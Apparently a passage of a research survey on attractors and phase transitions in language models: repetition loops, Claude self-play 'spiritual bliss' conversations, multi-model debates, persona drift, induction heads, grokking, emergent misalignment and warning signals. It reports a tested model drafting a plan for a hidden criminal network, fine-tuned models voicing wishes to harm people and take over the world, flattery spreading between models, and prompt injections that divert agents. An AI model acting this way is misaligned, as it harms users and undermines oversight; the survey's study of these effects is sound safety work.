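The logit lens, the simplest way to read a state, applies the model's output layer to it after each pass. This works well in Ouro, where *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports that the top token after the third pass matches the final one in 92 percent of cases. Here the lens reveals an early version of the answer but not the steps that led to it. For Huginn, *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) cites earlier work in which the logit lens showed no intermediate values.

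The Jacobian lens, which uses a linear approximation to estimate how a state will affect later layers, gave a different result for Huginn. A concept that appeared in the second or third pass stayed readable through all sixteen. But it was sustained by the text that enters at every pass, not by the looping state, so it isn't persistent internal state like the Sokoban plan. In Ouro, each new pass erased the concept and derived it again. A monitor built for one of these models might therefore check the wrong point in the other for the same information.

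Probes can also predict a property of the whole computation, such as whether it will succeed. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), probes on the states of a further-trained version of Ouro predicted, before the model answered, whether its answer would be correct. On a second set of 1,164 questions, the model's confidence in its tokens and some simple facts about each question predicted correctness as well as the probes did. Combining the hidden states with these measures raised the score by about 0.05, but the test didn't establish whether that gain was real.

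## Attractors in generated text and in conversations between models

A looped model can converge before it outputs its first token. When a model generates text, however, the context keeps growing, so only a pattern in the recent text can settle. The simplest example is a passage that the model repeats over and over.

### Repetition loops

Suppose a model has started to repeat a sentence. It leaves the loop only if it samples a token other than the one that continues the repetition. Let Δ be the gap between the score of that token and the score of its closest rival, and T the temperature. With a single rival, the softmax function gives

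chance of leaving at this step = e^(−Δ/T) / (1 + e^(−Δ/T))

For a gap of 2, the chance is 12 percent at temperature 1, 1.8 percent at 0.5 and 0.03 percent at 0.25. Farid points out that at low temperatures the chance follows the Arrhenius law, which describes how often molecules get over an energy barrier. The gap corresponds to the height of the barrier.

The gap grows as the loop continues, because each repetition adds a copy of the passage to the context, which raises the probability the model assigns to another repetition. Farid had two small open models, GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, continue 40 prompts for 320 tokens, always taking the top-scoring token. In each model, 37 of the 40 texts ended in a loop, typically 22 or 23 tokens long. In GPT-2, the smallest gap in a cycle had a median of 0.36 in the second cycle, 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. At temperature 0.5 and with only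 one competing token, these gaps correspond to a 33, 0.9 and 0.07 percent chance of leaving the loop at that point.

In most loops the gap levels off after a few cycles, so at any temperature above 0 the text eventually gets out. How long this takes depends on the chance r of leaving during one cycle. The chance of staying for N cycles is about e^(−rN), and at low temperatures r is about m·e^(−Δ/T), where m is the number of equally close rivals. Setting the chance of staying to one half gives the temperature

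T½ = Δ / ln(mN / ln 2)

Below T½, a loop will probably last longer than N cycles. In GPT-2, the median T½ fell from 0.67 for one cycle to 0.40 for 1,024 cycles. At temperature 0.5, a loop will therefore usually last through a one-cycle test but end during a 1,024-cycle test. Larger models needed higher temperatures to escape a loop. For 16 cycles, the median T½ was 0.43 in a Pythia model with 70 million weights and 0.64 in one with a billion.

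Farid also tried to break loops by raising the temperature whenever one appeared. At a base temperature of 0.3, this cut the share of GPT-2 texts that ended in an exact loop from 68 to 6 percent, but 94 percent of the texts were still repetitive. The extra randomness changed the choice of the next token, but the repeated passages stayed in the context and kept making more repetition likely. A fixed temperature of 0.8 worked better, with 82 percent of texts coherent by automatic measures.

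Some common sampling settings can make it impossible for a model to leave a repetition loop. Nucleus sampling keeps only the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.9. Once every token in the loop has a probability above 0.9, the model can only continue the loop. Developers often counter this with a penalty that lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) shows that a penalty with an upper limit only raises the probability at which the loop locks. If the penalty subtracts at most 2 from a token's score, that probability rises from 0.9 to 0.985. A penalty called DRY can break the loop because it grows exponentially with the length of the repeated passage, but it too is limited if the passage contains a token at which DRY restarts its count.

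Models that reason in text can also get stuck without repeating themselves exactly. Farid gave 18 school math problems to Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, at temperature 0.2. The model kept returning to the same step in slightly different words, and on 13 problems it reached its 1,024-token limit. It never entered an exact loop, so software that looks for exact repetition would not have flagged any of these texts.

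### Paraphrases that alternate

A loop can also run through separate calls to a model. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds. Each round used only the latest version as input, so the same state could recur, which is impossible when the context keeps growing.

The texts came close to alternating between two versions. GPT-4o-mini, for example, described the filibuster in one round as a "safeguard" against a majority "dominating" the minority, in the next as a "protection" against "overpowering" it, and then returned to the first wording. Wang and colleagues measured this by scoring how similar each text was to the one two rounds earlier, with 1 meaning identical. GPT-4o scored 0.81 and Llama 3 70B 0.60. A text that had stopped changing would also score 1,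 but texts one round apart differed more than texts two rounds apart, which is better evidence for a cycle.

The procedure favored convergence, because the researchers generated ten candidates in each round and kept the most probable one. Choosing a candidate at random weakened the cycle. The task also encourages alternation. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B, and a model given B has to return something other than B. When the researchers supplied the last two versions and asked for a text that differed from both, the model cycled through three versions.

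The cycle of two persisted when they switched among four prompts at random, and even when they alternated among four models. The task and the models' shared tendencies therefore explain the cycle better than the internals of any one network do.

Wang and colleagues also disturbed the cycle by changing 5 percent of the text after every round. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words lowered it to 0.62. The cycle can therefore withstand repeated small changes, but these results don't show whether the text would return to the same two versions after a single large change.

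### Claude in conversation with itself

The best-known example of an attractor in conversation comes from self-play, in which two instances of the same model talk to each other. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on tests of the model, describes connecting two instances with minimal prompts such as "You have complete freedom". Anthropic counted words across 200 conversations of 30 turns each.

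In 90 to 100 percent of conversations, the two instances quickly began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other effusively and used spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had turned to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or nearly empty messages. The word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation, and one conversation contained 2,725 copies of a spiral emoji. Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and reported that it had not trained the model to behave this way.

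Retellings often attach the highest percentage to the last stage. The forum post *'Spiritual bliss' attractor state* puts the share of conversations that reach bliss at about 100 percent, but Anthropic's figure of 90 to 100 percent is for conversations that turn to consciousness, and for the later spiritual themes it reports only "most". In Asterisk's interview *Claude Finds God*, the researcher who set up the experiments recalled that basically all the conversations went through the same stages but differed in exactly where they ended up.

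The outcome depended on the setup. When the instances could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually before any spiritual language appeared. In automated safety tests, where the model had a specific task or role, it entered the bliss state within 50 turns in about 13 percent of conversations.

Anthropic repeated the experiment for its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, running 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of several models. The spiritual ending appeared in 32 percent of conversations with Claude Opus 4.1 and in none with models from the 4.5 generation onward.

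| Model | Most common topic | A frequent ending |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Spiritual affirmations and symbols (32%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | How far the exchange is a performance (46%) | Single emoji sent back and forth (57%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty about its own experience (50%) | Coherent but circular talk about failing to end the conversation (55%) |

The spiritual content disappeared within a few model generations, so it isn't an inevitable result of connecting two language models. The loss of direction was more persistent. Some conversations began with a small task or question that the instances had generated, but this structure faded within a few turns, and the instances then produced either farewells or repetitive text.

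### Debates between different models

Anthropic tested only its own models, and always in self-play. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) compared seven models from several developers, both in self-play and paired with each other. The models debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. Each debate began with a neutral statement, and one participant had instructions to support it while the other opposed it.

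To compare the debates, Ko and Geiping used an embedding, which turns each response into a list of 384 numbers so that similar texts lie close together. They subtracted each topic's average, leaving mainly differences in how the models debated. In self-play, the models' trajectories started in a shared region and moved apart, and each model's final responses tended to lie in its own region.

They measured how distinct these regions were with a separation score:

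S(A) = (average squared distance from A's endpoints to those of the nearest other model) / (average squared distance from A's endpoints to their own center)

The scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash, and Ko and Geiping treat any value above 1 as a sign of separation. But the score can never be below 1. If W(A) and W(B) are the spreads of two clusters (the average squared distance of each cluster's points from its center) and D is the distance between the centers, then

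S(A) = 1 + (W(B) + D²) / W(A)

Two clusters with the same center and spread would score 2. Four of the eight published scores are lower, including Claude Opus's, which ran for only ten turns. For Nemotron, the formula implies that the center of some other model's cluster is at most 0.7 times as far away as Nemotron's own endpoints typically are. The scores alone therefore don't show that the regions are separate.

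The control experiments are better evidence. When Ko and Geiping replaced the opposing roles with two neutral discussants, the models' trajectories still separated. Some of the debates were repeated with three random seeds and reached similar endpoints, and the pattern was similar with a different embedding.

When two different models debated, their endpoints were on average 24 percent closer together than their self-play endpoints had been. The endpoints of GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano were 68 percent closer, while those of Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash were slightly farther apart. To find out which model moved, Ko and Geiping drew a line from each model's self-play endpoint to its partner's and measured how far along it the model ended up, where 0 means no movement toward the partner and 1 means the whole distance. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least, at 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano most, at 0.67. The models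 moved even farther at right angles to the line, by about 0.8 of its length, so they did more than move toward each other.

Some of this apparent pull would occur without any influence, because a model's last response varies from run to run. If a self-play debate ends unusually far from the partner's endpoint, the next debate will probably end closer to it, whichever model is the partner. If this random variation is equally large in both models and much larger than the average difference between them, two models with no effect on each other would show a pull of about 0.5 and a sideways movement of about 0.87, close to many of the measured values. A model whose last responses varied more would also look easier to influence. Measuring the "pull" between repeated self-play runs of a single model would show how much of the effect is random.

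The content of the debates is separate evidence that models influence their partners. Ko and Geiping had another language model rate eight traits in every turn on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Haiku 4.5 commented on the conversation itself far more than any other model, with a rating of 0.33 compared with 0.12 for the next highest, and its partners did so more than they had in self-play. Models that were more flattering in self-play also made their partners more flattering. In Anthropic's unstructured conversations, Claude Haiku 4.5 again focused on the conversation itself most often, in half of all cases. The two experiments used very different prompts, so this tendency probably comes from the model rather than the prompts.

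After every turn, Ko and Geiping had each model fill in a questionnaire about its position. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models usually drifted toward neutral positions, but some GPT models that had to oppose a statement became more supportive of it. Grok kept an extreme position throughout.

### Pushing a text loop out of its pattern

*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) tested what happens after a deliberate disturbance, which was not tested in any of the conversations above. The experiments used text that a model, mainly GPT-4o mini, kept extending. In each of 30 steps, the software added the model's latest output to the context. At one step, Kaplanski inserted a passage written to fit the text, then used an embedding to sort the results into clusters.

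About 40 inserted tokens were enough to make half the runs end in a different cluster from an undisturbed run of the same prompt. But 35 percent of undisturbed pairs also ended in different clusters because of random sampling. The largest increase over this baseline was 32 percentage points, with 400 inserted tokens. Removing the randomness might not make such runs predictable, since *Chaos in reason* reports that tiny changes to a prompt's vectors can make reasoning texts diverge in sudden jumps even under a deterministic update.

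Whether the change lasted depended on how much of the text the software kept. When it kept only the latest 12,000 characters, inserting 400 tokens left the text outside its original cluster at the end of 36 percent of runs. The text stayed in the cluster it had first moved to in only about 16 percent. When the software kept the full history, inserting about 400 tokens left half the runs outside their original cluster at the end, and inserting 1,500 left 75 to 80 percent outside. With 1,500 tokens, about half stayed in the same new cluster (uncertainty range 41 to 61 percent).

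With the shorter memory, the inserted passage had usually dropped out of the context before the final measurement, so the text may have returned to its old pattern because the software had deleted the disturbance. With the full history, the passage stayed in the context at every later step. This is like holding an input on the one-unit network instead of applying it once, so a lasting change does not prove that the text had entered another basin of attraction.

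A measurement after 30 steps also can't show that a change is permanent. With 2,000 inserted tokens, 32 percent of runs were still in their new cluster at the end, fewer than with 1,500 tokens. Most of this dip disappeared when Kaplanski continued the runs for another 50 steps.

Some loops discard the old text and keep only the latest output. Inserting a passage into these loops replaced the entire state, which is why they seemed very easy to redirect. When the model received the passage once without it becoming the next state, only 12 to 32 percent of runs moved to a different cluster.

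### How well the word "attractor" fits

An attractor should draw in trajectories from many starting points. The spiritual conversations do this only within a narrow range of starting points, since nearly all the prompts were variations on an invitation to do anything. The safety tests covered a wider range, and about 13 percent of those interactions turned spiritual. The paraphrase cycles are more like many small attractors, because each original sentence leads to its own pair of texts.

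Trajectories should also return to an attractor after a small disturbance, a property that some researchers use to define goals. The measurements of repetition loops show how long a text stays in the loop, but not whether it returns after leaving. Researchers could test this directly in the spiritual conversations by inserting an unrelated question at turn 25, letting the instances answer it, and checking whether they drift back to spiritual topics. Neither of Anthropic's accounts describes such a test. The 13 percent rate is weaker evidence of the same kind, because in those conversations the model moved away from a task that the tester was still pursuing.

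The answer also depends on how researchers decide whether two texts are in the same place. Grok's endpoints in the two debating roles were close together in the embedding, although its stated positions stayed far apart. Subtracting each topic's average hides differences in subject matter, and Kaplanski's results changed somewhat depending on whether the embedding covered the latest reply or the last 4,000 characters. "Attractor" is therefore a reasonable name for a recurrent pattern in one feature of the text, such as its topic or tone, but a claim about an attractor should specify that feature and the procedure that generated the text.

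### Why conversations converge

One explanation is that small biases accumulate. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares the conversations to games of telephone with AI-generated pictures, which tend to end in racial caricatures. If each instance of Claude responds with slightly more warmth or interest in consciousness than its partner showed, a small tendency can come to dominate the conversation. A tendency that grew by 10 percent per turn would be about 17 times as strong after 30 turns. This would explain why the endings differ among models with different habits. But Ko and Geiping found that models without an assigned side settled at a stable level of support for a statement instead of becoming steadily more extreme, so not every tendency keeps growing.

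Another explanation is the character the model plays. Developers train a chat model to respond as an assistant, but the blogger Nostalgebraist has argued that this character is poorly defined and that models fill the gaps with patterns from their training data. Ko and Geiping connect this to attractors. Without a human to respond to, a model may fall back on the version of the character that training reinforced most. Each model was trained differently, so the changes from Claude Opus 4.1 to Mythos Preview fit this explanation, but accumulating biases would explain them equally well.

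The structure of the conversation may matter more than either. Two models with no task, no new information and no way to stop must keep replying to each other, even to goodbyes. This would explain why Opus 4 ended its conversations early when it could, and why in many Mythos Preview conversations the models kept returning to their inability to end the conversation.

In a related test by Anthropic, a user repeatedly sent Mythos Preview only the word "hi". After about seven turns, the model usually started a story or game, which became more elaborate over the next 50 to 100 turns. Eventually its replies shrank to one or two emoji or a "hi". This kind of collapse therefore does not require a second model to echo and strengthen every tendency, although the model's own earlier replies were still in the context and may have had a similar effect.

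These explanations can all be partly right. The structure of the conversation best explains the slide into repetition, which continued across model generations. The biases and character of a particular model probably determine whether it repeats blessings, emoji or farewells. To help separate these causes, researchers could give one model a task and another the same prompt without the task, and test each with and without a way to stop.

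### Drift from the assistant character

Models can also move away from the assistant character when they talk to people, which is called persona drift. Ko and Geiping cite a 2024 study in which Li and colleagues found significant drift within eight rounds when Llama 2 70B talked to itself. Li and colleagues suggested that the model's attention to the initial instructions weakens as the conversation grows, and they proposed a method that gives those instructions more weight.

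In 2026, Lu and colleagues looked for the drift in models' activations and found a direction, which they named the Assistant Axis, that tracks how closely a model keeps to its assistant character. Models moved away from the assistant end during long conversations, especially when users asked them to reflect on themselves or were emotionally vulnerable. When the researchers pushed activations far from the assistant end, models often adopted a mystical, theatrical style. Drift along the axis is plausibly part of the spiritual conversations, which were full of self-reflection, but confirming this would require measuring a model's position on the axis as such a conversation develops.

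Lu and colleagues limited the drift by keeping the activations within a fixed range along the axis. This changes the network's computation, whereas changing the temperature affects only how the next token is chosen. The earlier replies still remain in the context, so a conversation that has already drifted would keep pushing the model in the same direction. The limit might also interfere when a user has a good reason to ask for another character, as in fiction.

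### What single-turn tests would miss

A test that sends one prompt and reads one reply cannot detect a change that develops over many turns. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, an automated tester tried to get Claude Opus 4 to behave dangerously. Early on, the model wrote a plan for a hidden criminal network, and much later it was producing Buddhist phrases. A short test would have recorded only the plan, which a test of only the final messages could have missed.

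Single-turn tests also miss how a conversation partner can change a model's behavior. A developer might find that a model rarely flatters users and then connect it to another model that brings out more flattery. Many tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material such as a web page, check only whether the model obeys immediately. Kaplanski argues that they should also check whether the model is still diverted from its task several steps later.

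All these effects appear in the text, so a long enough input-output test can find them without access to the network's internals. One call to a standard transformer can contain a long history, so a tester could even put the first 29 turns into a single prompt, but someone usually has to run the conversation first to get them. The dynamical view suggests what to vary in such runs, including their length, the partner, the option to stop and the amount of history the software keeps. In Kaplanski's loops, inserting about 400 tokens with the same model led to a lasting departure in 36 percent of runs with a short memory and about 50 percent with a full one.

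## Phase transitions during training

A model's average loss usually falls smoothly during training, but a particular ability can appear within a small part of the run. Researchers call these sudden changes phase transitions, by analogy with water freezing. They matter for safety because if a dangerous ability or tendency can appear this quickly, a good test result at one checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) is weak evidence about the next.

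### What researchers mean by a phase transition

In its simplest sense, a phase transition is a sharp bend in a training curve, such as loss or test score. To show one, researchers need closely spaced checkpoints and a measure that can register gradual improvement. They should also repeat the run with different random starting weights.

"Phase transition" can also mean a change of mechanism, in which the network starts to compute its answers differently. A training curve alone can't show this, so researchers have to find the parts of the network that carry out the new computation and show that they form when the transition occurs. They then have to remove those parts, or change when they form, and see whether the network's ability changes too.

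In Bayesian statistics, a phase transition is a shift in the posterior, the probability distribution over all possible weights given the data, as the number of training examples increases, rather than the number of training steps. Beyond a critical number of examples, the lower loss of a more complex solution outweighs the preference for simpler solutions described earlier, and most of the probability moves to the more complex solution. Researchers can show this by calculating the posterior or sampling from it at many data sizes. A training curve is not enough, because a training run follows a single path through the possible weights.

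In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) found a case where the posterior shifts to a new solution but training does not. Their tiny network compresses six inputs into two numbers and reconstructs the inputs from them. The weights for each input can be drawn as an arrow in a plane, and in the solutions that matter most the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. A pentagon represents five inputs and ignores the sixth, while a hexagon represents all six. The posterior moved from the pentagon to the hexagon when the dataset reached 600 to 700 examples, close to the predicted 600. In training runs with 1,000 examples, the loss fell in steps as the arrows went from a square to a pentagon, but they never saw a run continue to the hexagon. They suggest that the two solutions may be too far apart, or the barrier between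 them too high, for SGD to cross easily.

Chen and colleagues conjecture that a transition during training usually has a Bayesian counterpart, more reliably than a Bayesian transition has a counterpart in training. Their analysis supports a Bayesian counterpart for most of the training transitions they saw but is inconclusive for two.

### Induction heads

The best-documented transition in language models is the formation of induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the text. If "Dursley" followed "Mrs" before, an induction head raises the score of "Dursley" when "Mrs" comes up again. This takes two attention heads (separate attention units) in different layers:

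1. At every token, a head in an earlier layer looks one place back and adds what it finds to the token's vector. The vector for "Dursley" now contains the information that "Mrs" came before it.
2. When "Mrs" appears again, a head in a later layer looks for a token that came after "Mrs", finds "Dursley" and copies it into the prediction.

One standard attention layer is not enough because "Dursley" and the second "Mrs" share no information until the first head supplies it, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains. The rule works for any pair of tokens, so researchers can test for it with a random sequence repeated twice, where knowledge of language doesn't help.

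Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. To measure how much a model learns from its context, they compared its loss, in nats, at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. In models with more than one layer, the loss at the 500th token was less than 0.15 nats lower than at the 50th until about 2.5 billion training tokens. By 5 billion, the gap had grown to about 0.4 nats, and it stayed about the same for the rest of training. A gap of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. Induction heads formed in the same window, which was 1 to 2 percent of training for large models, and the overall loss curve showed a small bump.

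Some predictions got worse. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had always preceded "Dursley" until then.

The timing alone doesn't show that induction heads caused the improvement. Olsson and colleagues point out that the models might have learned to combine layers at this point, which would make other mechanisms possible at the same time as induction heads. They therefore changed the architecture so that a single head could match on the previous token as well as the current one, without relying on an earlier layer. One-layer models, which otherwise learn little from context, then showed the improvement, and deeper models showed it earlier than before. The researchers also removed heads from trained models and found that, in small attention-only models, almost all learning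 from context depended on the induction heads.

This is good evidence of both a bend in the curve and a change of mechanism, at least in small models. For the largest models, the researchers ran no removal experiments and had only about 15 checkpoints, so the evidence is mainly correlational. An ability can also outlast the mechanism that first produced it. Barez and colleagues cite later work in which induction heads turned into a different type of head, which came to do most of the learning from examples in the prompt.

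Later experiments with small networks show the change more clearly. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), a network first learned to guess between the two labels in its prompt, then jumped to 99.99 percent accuracy as induction circuits formed. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) contrasts this single jump with the several phases in which circuits emerge on a richer task.

*Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) connected the first step of an induction head to a shift in the posterior. The paper studied a single attention layer that has to output the previous token at each position. In theory, at about 300 training examples, the most probable attention pattern jumps from almost uniform to concentrated on the previous token. With linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, the layer first learns to attend to all tokens equally and then shifts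 gradually toward the previous one. Networks trained with Adam behaved as predicted in both cases.

This suggests that the softmax makes the transition abrupt and that models with linear attention should learn the copying step more gradually. But the jump in the theory appears when comparing networks trained on different amounts of data, so it doesn't directly show how quickly a single network changes during training.

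### Grokking

In grokking, a network memorizes its training examples early but learns to handle new ones only much later. Power and colleagues described it in 2022 in small networks that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. A network trained on some pairs of numbers soon adds all of those pairs correctly, but its accuracy on the remaining pairs stays near chance for thousands of steps and then rises sharply.

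How long this takes depends on the training settings. In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) trained two-layer transformers on 40 percent of the pairs. The networks took about 3,400 steps on average to reach 99 percent accuracy on new pairs when weight decay (a constant pull of the weights toward zero) was set to 1, and about 1,500 when it was set to 2.

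According to Barez and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues explained the delay in 2023. They first found that the trained network adds numbers using trigonometric identities. They then defined progress measures, which are calculated from the network's internals and show how far this mechanism has developed, and applied them to earlier checkpoints. The mechanism had grown gradually throughout the plateau, while memorized answers still dominated the output. Test accuracy jumped once the mechanism was complete and training had removed the memorizing parts.

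In another account of grokking, memorization competes with a general solution, and weight decay favors the general solution because it needs smaller weights. Experiments confirmed this account's prediction that a network could also lose its ability to generalize. Grokking occurs almost exclusively in narrow tasks like this one, where the network sees the same examples many times. Barez and colleagues warn that nobody has shown that quantitative results about grokking carry over to the training of large language models.

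### Whether the measure creates the jump

Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many sudden abilities are products of the way researchers score them. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, counts as correct only if all ten are right, and the model's chance of getting each token right improves steadily:

| Chance that one token is right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
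| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The model improves at every stage, but someone who saw only the right-hand column might conclude that it had suddenly learned the task.

This objection applies to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025). Hong and Hong trained a model with 3.6 million weights to write Shakespeare letter by letter and found a transition in measures such as the number of correct words, but not in the loss. A word is correct only if all its letters are, so the model could produce the same pattern by getting steadily better at choosing letters. Hong and Hong also used statistics that aren't all-or-nothing in this way, but these still describe how the model uses whole words.

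The objection doesn't explain the jump associated with induction heads, because Olsson and colleagues measured it in the loss, which also reflects partial improvement. Barez and colleagues cite other sharp changes in continuous measures, both of the loss on single examples and of internal representations. They conclude that the choice of measure explains some reported transitions but not all.

Even a real jump in the loss doesn't mean that any one part of the network changed suddenly. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, many attention heads gradually became more like induction heads, and their combined effect produced the sharp change. Conversely, the average loss can fall smoothly even when a network learns many small skills abruptly, if it learns them at different times.

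A jump that comes from the scoring can still matter for safety. A plan for an attack may be useless until every step is right, so an all-or-nothing score may be the right measure of the danger. The objection is still useful in practice because it gives testers a reason to look for a smoother measure that could have shown the danger approaching. Progress measures apply this idea to the network's internals, but Nanda and colleagues could define theirs only after studying the finished mechanism.

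### Emergent misalignment

The transition most relevant to safety may be emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o on code with security flaws. Some of the model's answers to unrelated questions then expressed a willingness to harm people and a wish to take over the world.

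In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested how common this is and when it appears. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion weights, on 5,400 examples of insecure code. For comparison, they fine-tuned copies of the same models on secure code. Each model then completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. For that opening, the secure-code version of DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship, while the insecure-code version wrote about threatening and killing the friend. Another language model scored every completion from 0 to 10, where 10 meant fully aligned.

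Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly more misaligned than their secure-code versions in both runs. The gap was 3.1 and 4.4 points for DeepSeek and 1.0 and 1.2 points for Qwen. Three other models showed the effect in one run, and seven showed it in neither.

To find out when it began, the researchers tested about eight checkpoints from each run of roughly 40 steps. In the seven runs with misalignment, they looked for the last checkpoint without a significant gap:

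| Model and run | Last checkpoint without a significant gap | Share of the coding task already learned |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first run | Step 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second run | Step 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | Step 36 | 99% |
| Qwen3-235B, first run | Step 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B, second run | Step 12 | 75% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | Step 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Step 28 | 87% |

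By then, the models had learned an average of 93 percent of the task in only about half of the training steps. In DeepSeek's first run, the gap stayed near zero until step 8 and then grew sharply. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment comes from continuing to train after the model has learned the task, and that stopping early can prevent it. They also cite a 2025 study by Arnold and Lörch in which alignment deteriorated last, after the model's style and persona had changed.

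The order was different for models trained on reckless medical advice. All 12 became misaligned, on average after learning 39 percent of the task, and stopping training early never prevented misalignment in a model that had learned at least 90 percent of the task. The test's questions about harm and safety are much closer to medical advice than to code, so part of this result may be the trained behavior itself rather than a broader change.

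In most of the insecure-code runs where truthfulness declined, it did so after the model had learned the task. But in one run of Llama-3.1-70B, it declined before the model had made any measurable progress on the task. Truthfulness and alignment both declined in only five of the 15 runs where at least one did, so someone who monitored only one could miss a decline in the other.

These experiments show a bend in a behavioral score, but they don't show what changed inside the models. The exact timing is also uncertain. A checkpoint without a significant gap may still have a small one, so misalignment may begin earlier and more gradually than the table suggests.

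Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found evidence of a smoother process. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 32 billion weights, along with some Phi-4 models, on several kinds of bad data, including risky financial advice. In most cases, misalignment rose logarithmically as the training loss fell. They also tried several learning rate schedules to see whether a different path through training would produce a better-aligned model, but none clearly did so at a similar or lower loss. In this setting, a model's alignment seemed to depend more on the loss it reached than on the path it took.

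These results may be compatible with those of Schreiber and Goldstein. If each halving of the loss adds about the same amount of misalignment, a model can keep becoming more misaligned after its task score has leveled off, because the loss can halve several more times while the score hardly changes. Misalignment that rises smoothly as the loss falls can also seem to jump over time if the loss drops quickly, as it did in some of Zhang and colleagues' runs. To test this explanation, researchers would need to record the loss, task score and misalignment at closely spaced checkpoints of the same runs.

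### Warning signals and false alarms

A useful warning signal must appear early enough for developers to act, and it must rarely appear in runs where no transition follows. Studies of grokking often test only the first requirement. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports that a measure of the loss landscape rose before grokking in all 11 runs where the rise was detectable. But 12 of the 13 runs in that experiment grokked, which leaves only one run for checking false alarms. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) finds that, 100 to 200 epochs (passes through the training data) in advance, an internal measure separates runs that will grok from those that won't. However, the average curve shows a clear threshold only after the researchers align the runs by the moment of grokking, which a forecaster doesn't know. The size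 of the weights is even less useful because it typically shifts during or after the transition, as *ILDR* (2026) notes.

Wang and colleagues did measure false alarms in their grokking experiments. They recorded the probabilities that a network gave to the correct answers on 100 examples and fitted a linear update rule to how these changed over a short window. When the linear rule fits badly, the network may be moving from one regime to another. On 17 new runs, the results depended heavily on how large an error set off the alarm:

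| Alarm rule | Grokking runs detected, out of 5 | False alarms, out of 12 other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Error above 5 times its usual level | 5 | 11 |
| Error above 10 times its usual level, in two windows in a row | 4 | 6 |
| Error above 20 times its usual level | 2 | 3 |

The middle rule, which the researchers had chosen in advance, gave a median warning of 1,068 steps, but with so few runs the uncertainty range was 142 to 2,426. On another set of runs, the same rule detected no grokking. These results are much less encouraging than the method's ranking score of 0.93. That score means a run that grokked usually had a higher alarm score than one that didn't, which is of little use to a developer who can't tell where to set the threshold.

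False alarms become a bigger problem when the event is rare. With the middle rule, six of the ten alarms were false, although almost a third of the runs grokked. If only one run in 100 led to a dangerous transition and the error rates stayed the same, about 62 of every 63 alarms would be false.

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) got much better results with induction heads, whose mechanism is known. The warning signal was the formation of the head that attends to the previous token, which is the first step of the circuit. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers differing only in random seed. They learned to copy repeated sequences after 5,650 to 7,400 steps, and the signal appeared a median of 975 steps earlier. A threshold on the training loss predicted the order of the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice.

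Howe also trained networks that could not develop induction heads, either because they had only one layer or because their training text contained no repetition. The signal gave no false alarms in these 15 runs. Howe then designed an artificial language in which looking at the previous token is useful even without induction, and there the signal gave a false alarm in all ten runs where induction was impossible. An alarm that also required the first signs of copying in the network's behavior gave no false alarms. In runs where induction could develop, this stricter alarm still came a median of 1,900 steps before the ability.

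The correctly designed alarm gave no false alarms in 33 runs across all the experiments, so the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9 percent.

The delay between the signal and the ability also changed with the training settings, and halving the learning rate made it 2.3 times as long. In 80 runs, the signal appeared about 84 percent of the way to the ability's appearance, so Howe began predicting a proportional delay instead of a fixed one. Before testing this, Howe predicted that the ability would appear at 1.11 to 1.36 times the time of the signal, and it did in all five runs at a new learning rate.

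Other signals failed when the training method changed. In Howe's grokking experiments, a forecaster that combined several measurements gave 10,400 steps of warning in ordinary runs. When Howe changed the training so that the size of the weights no longer tracked progress, the measurements that had prevented false alarms stopped working, and the warning time dropped to zero.

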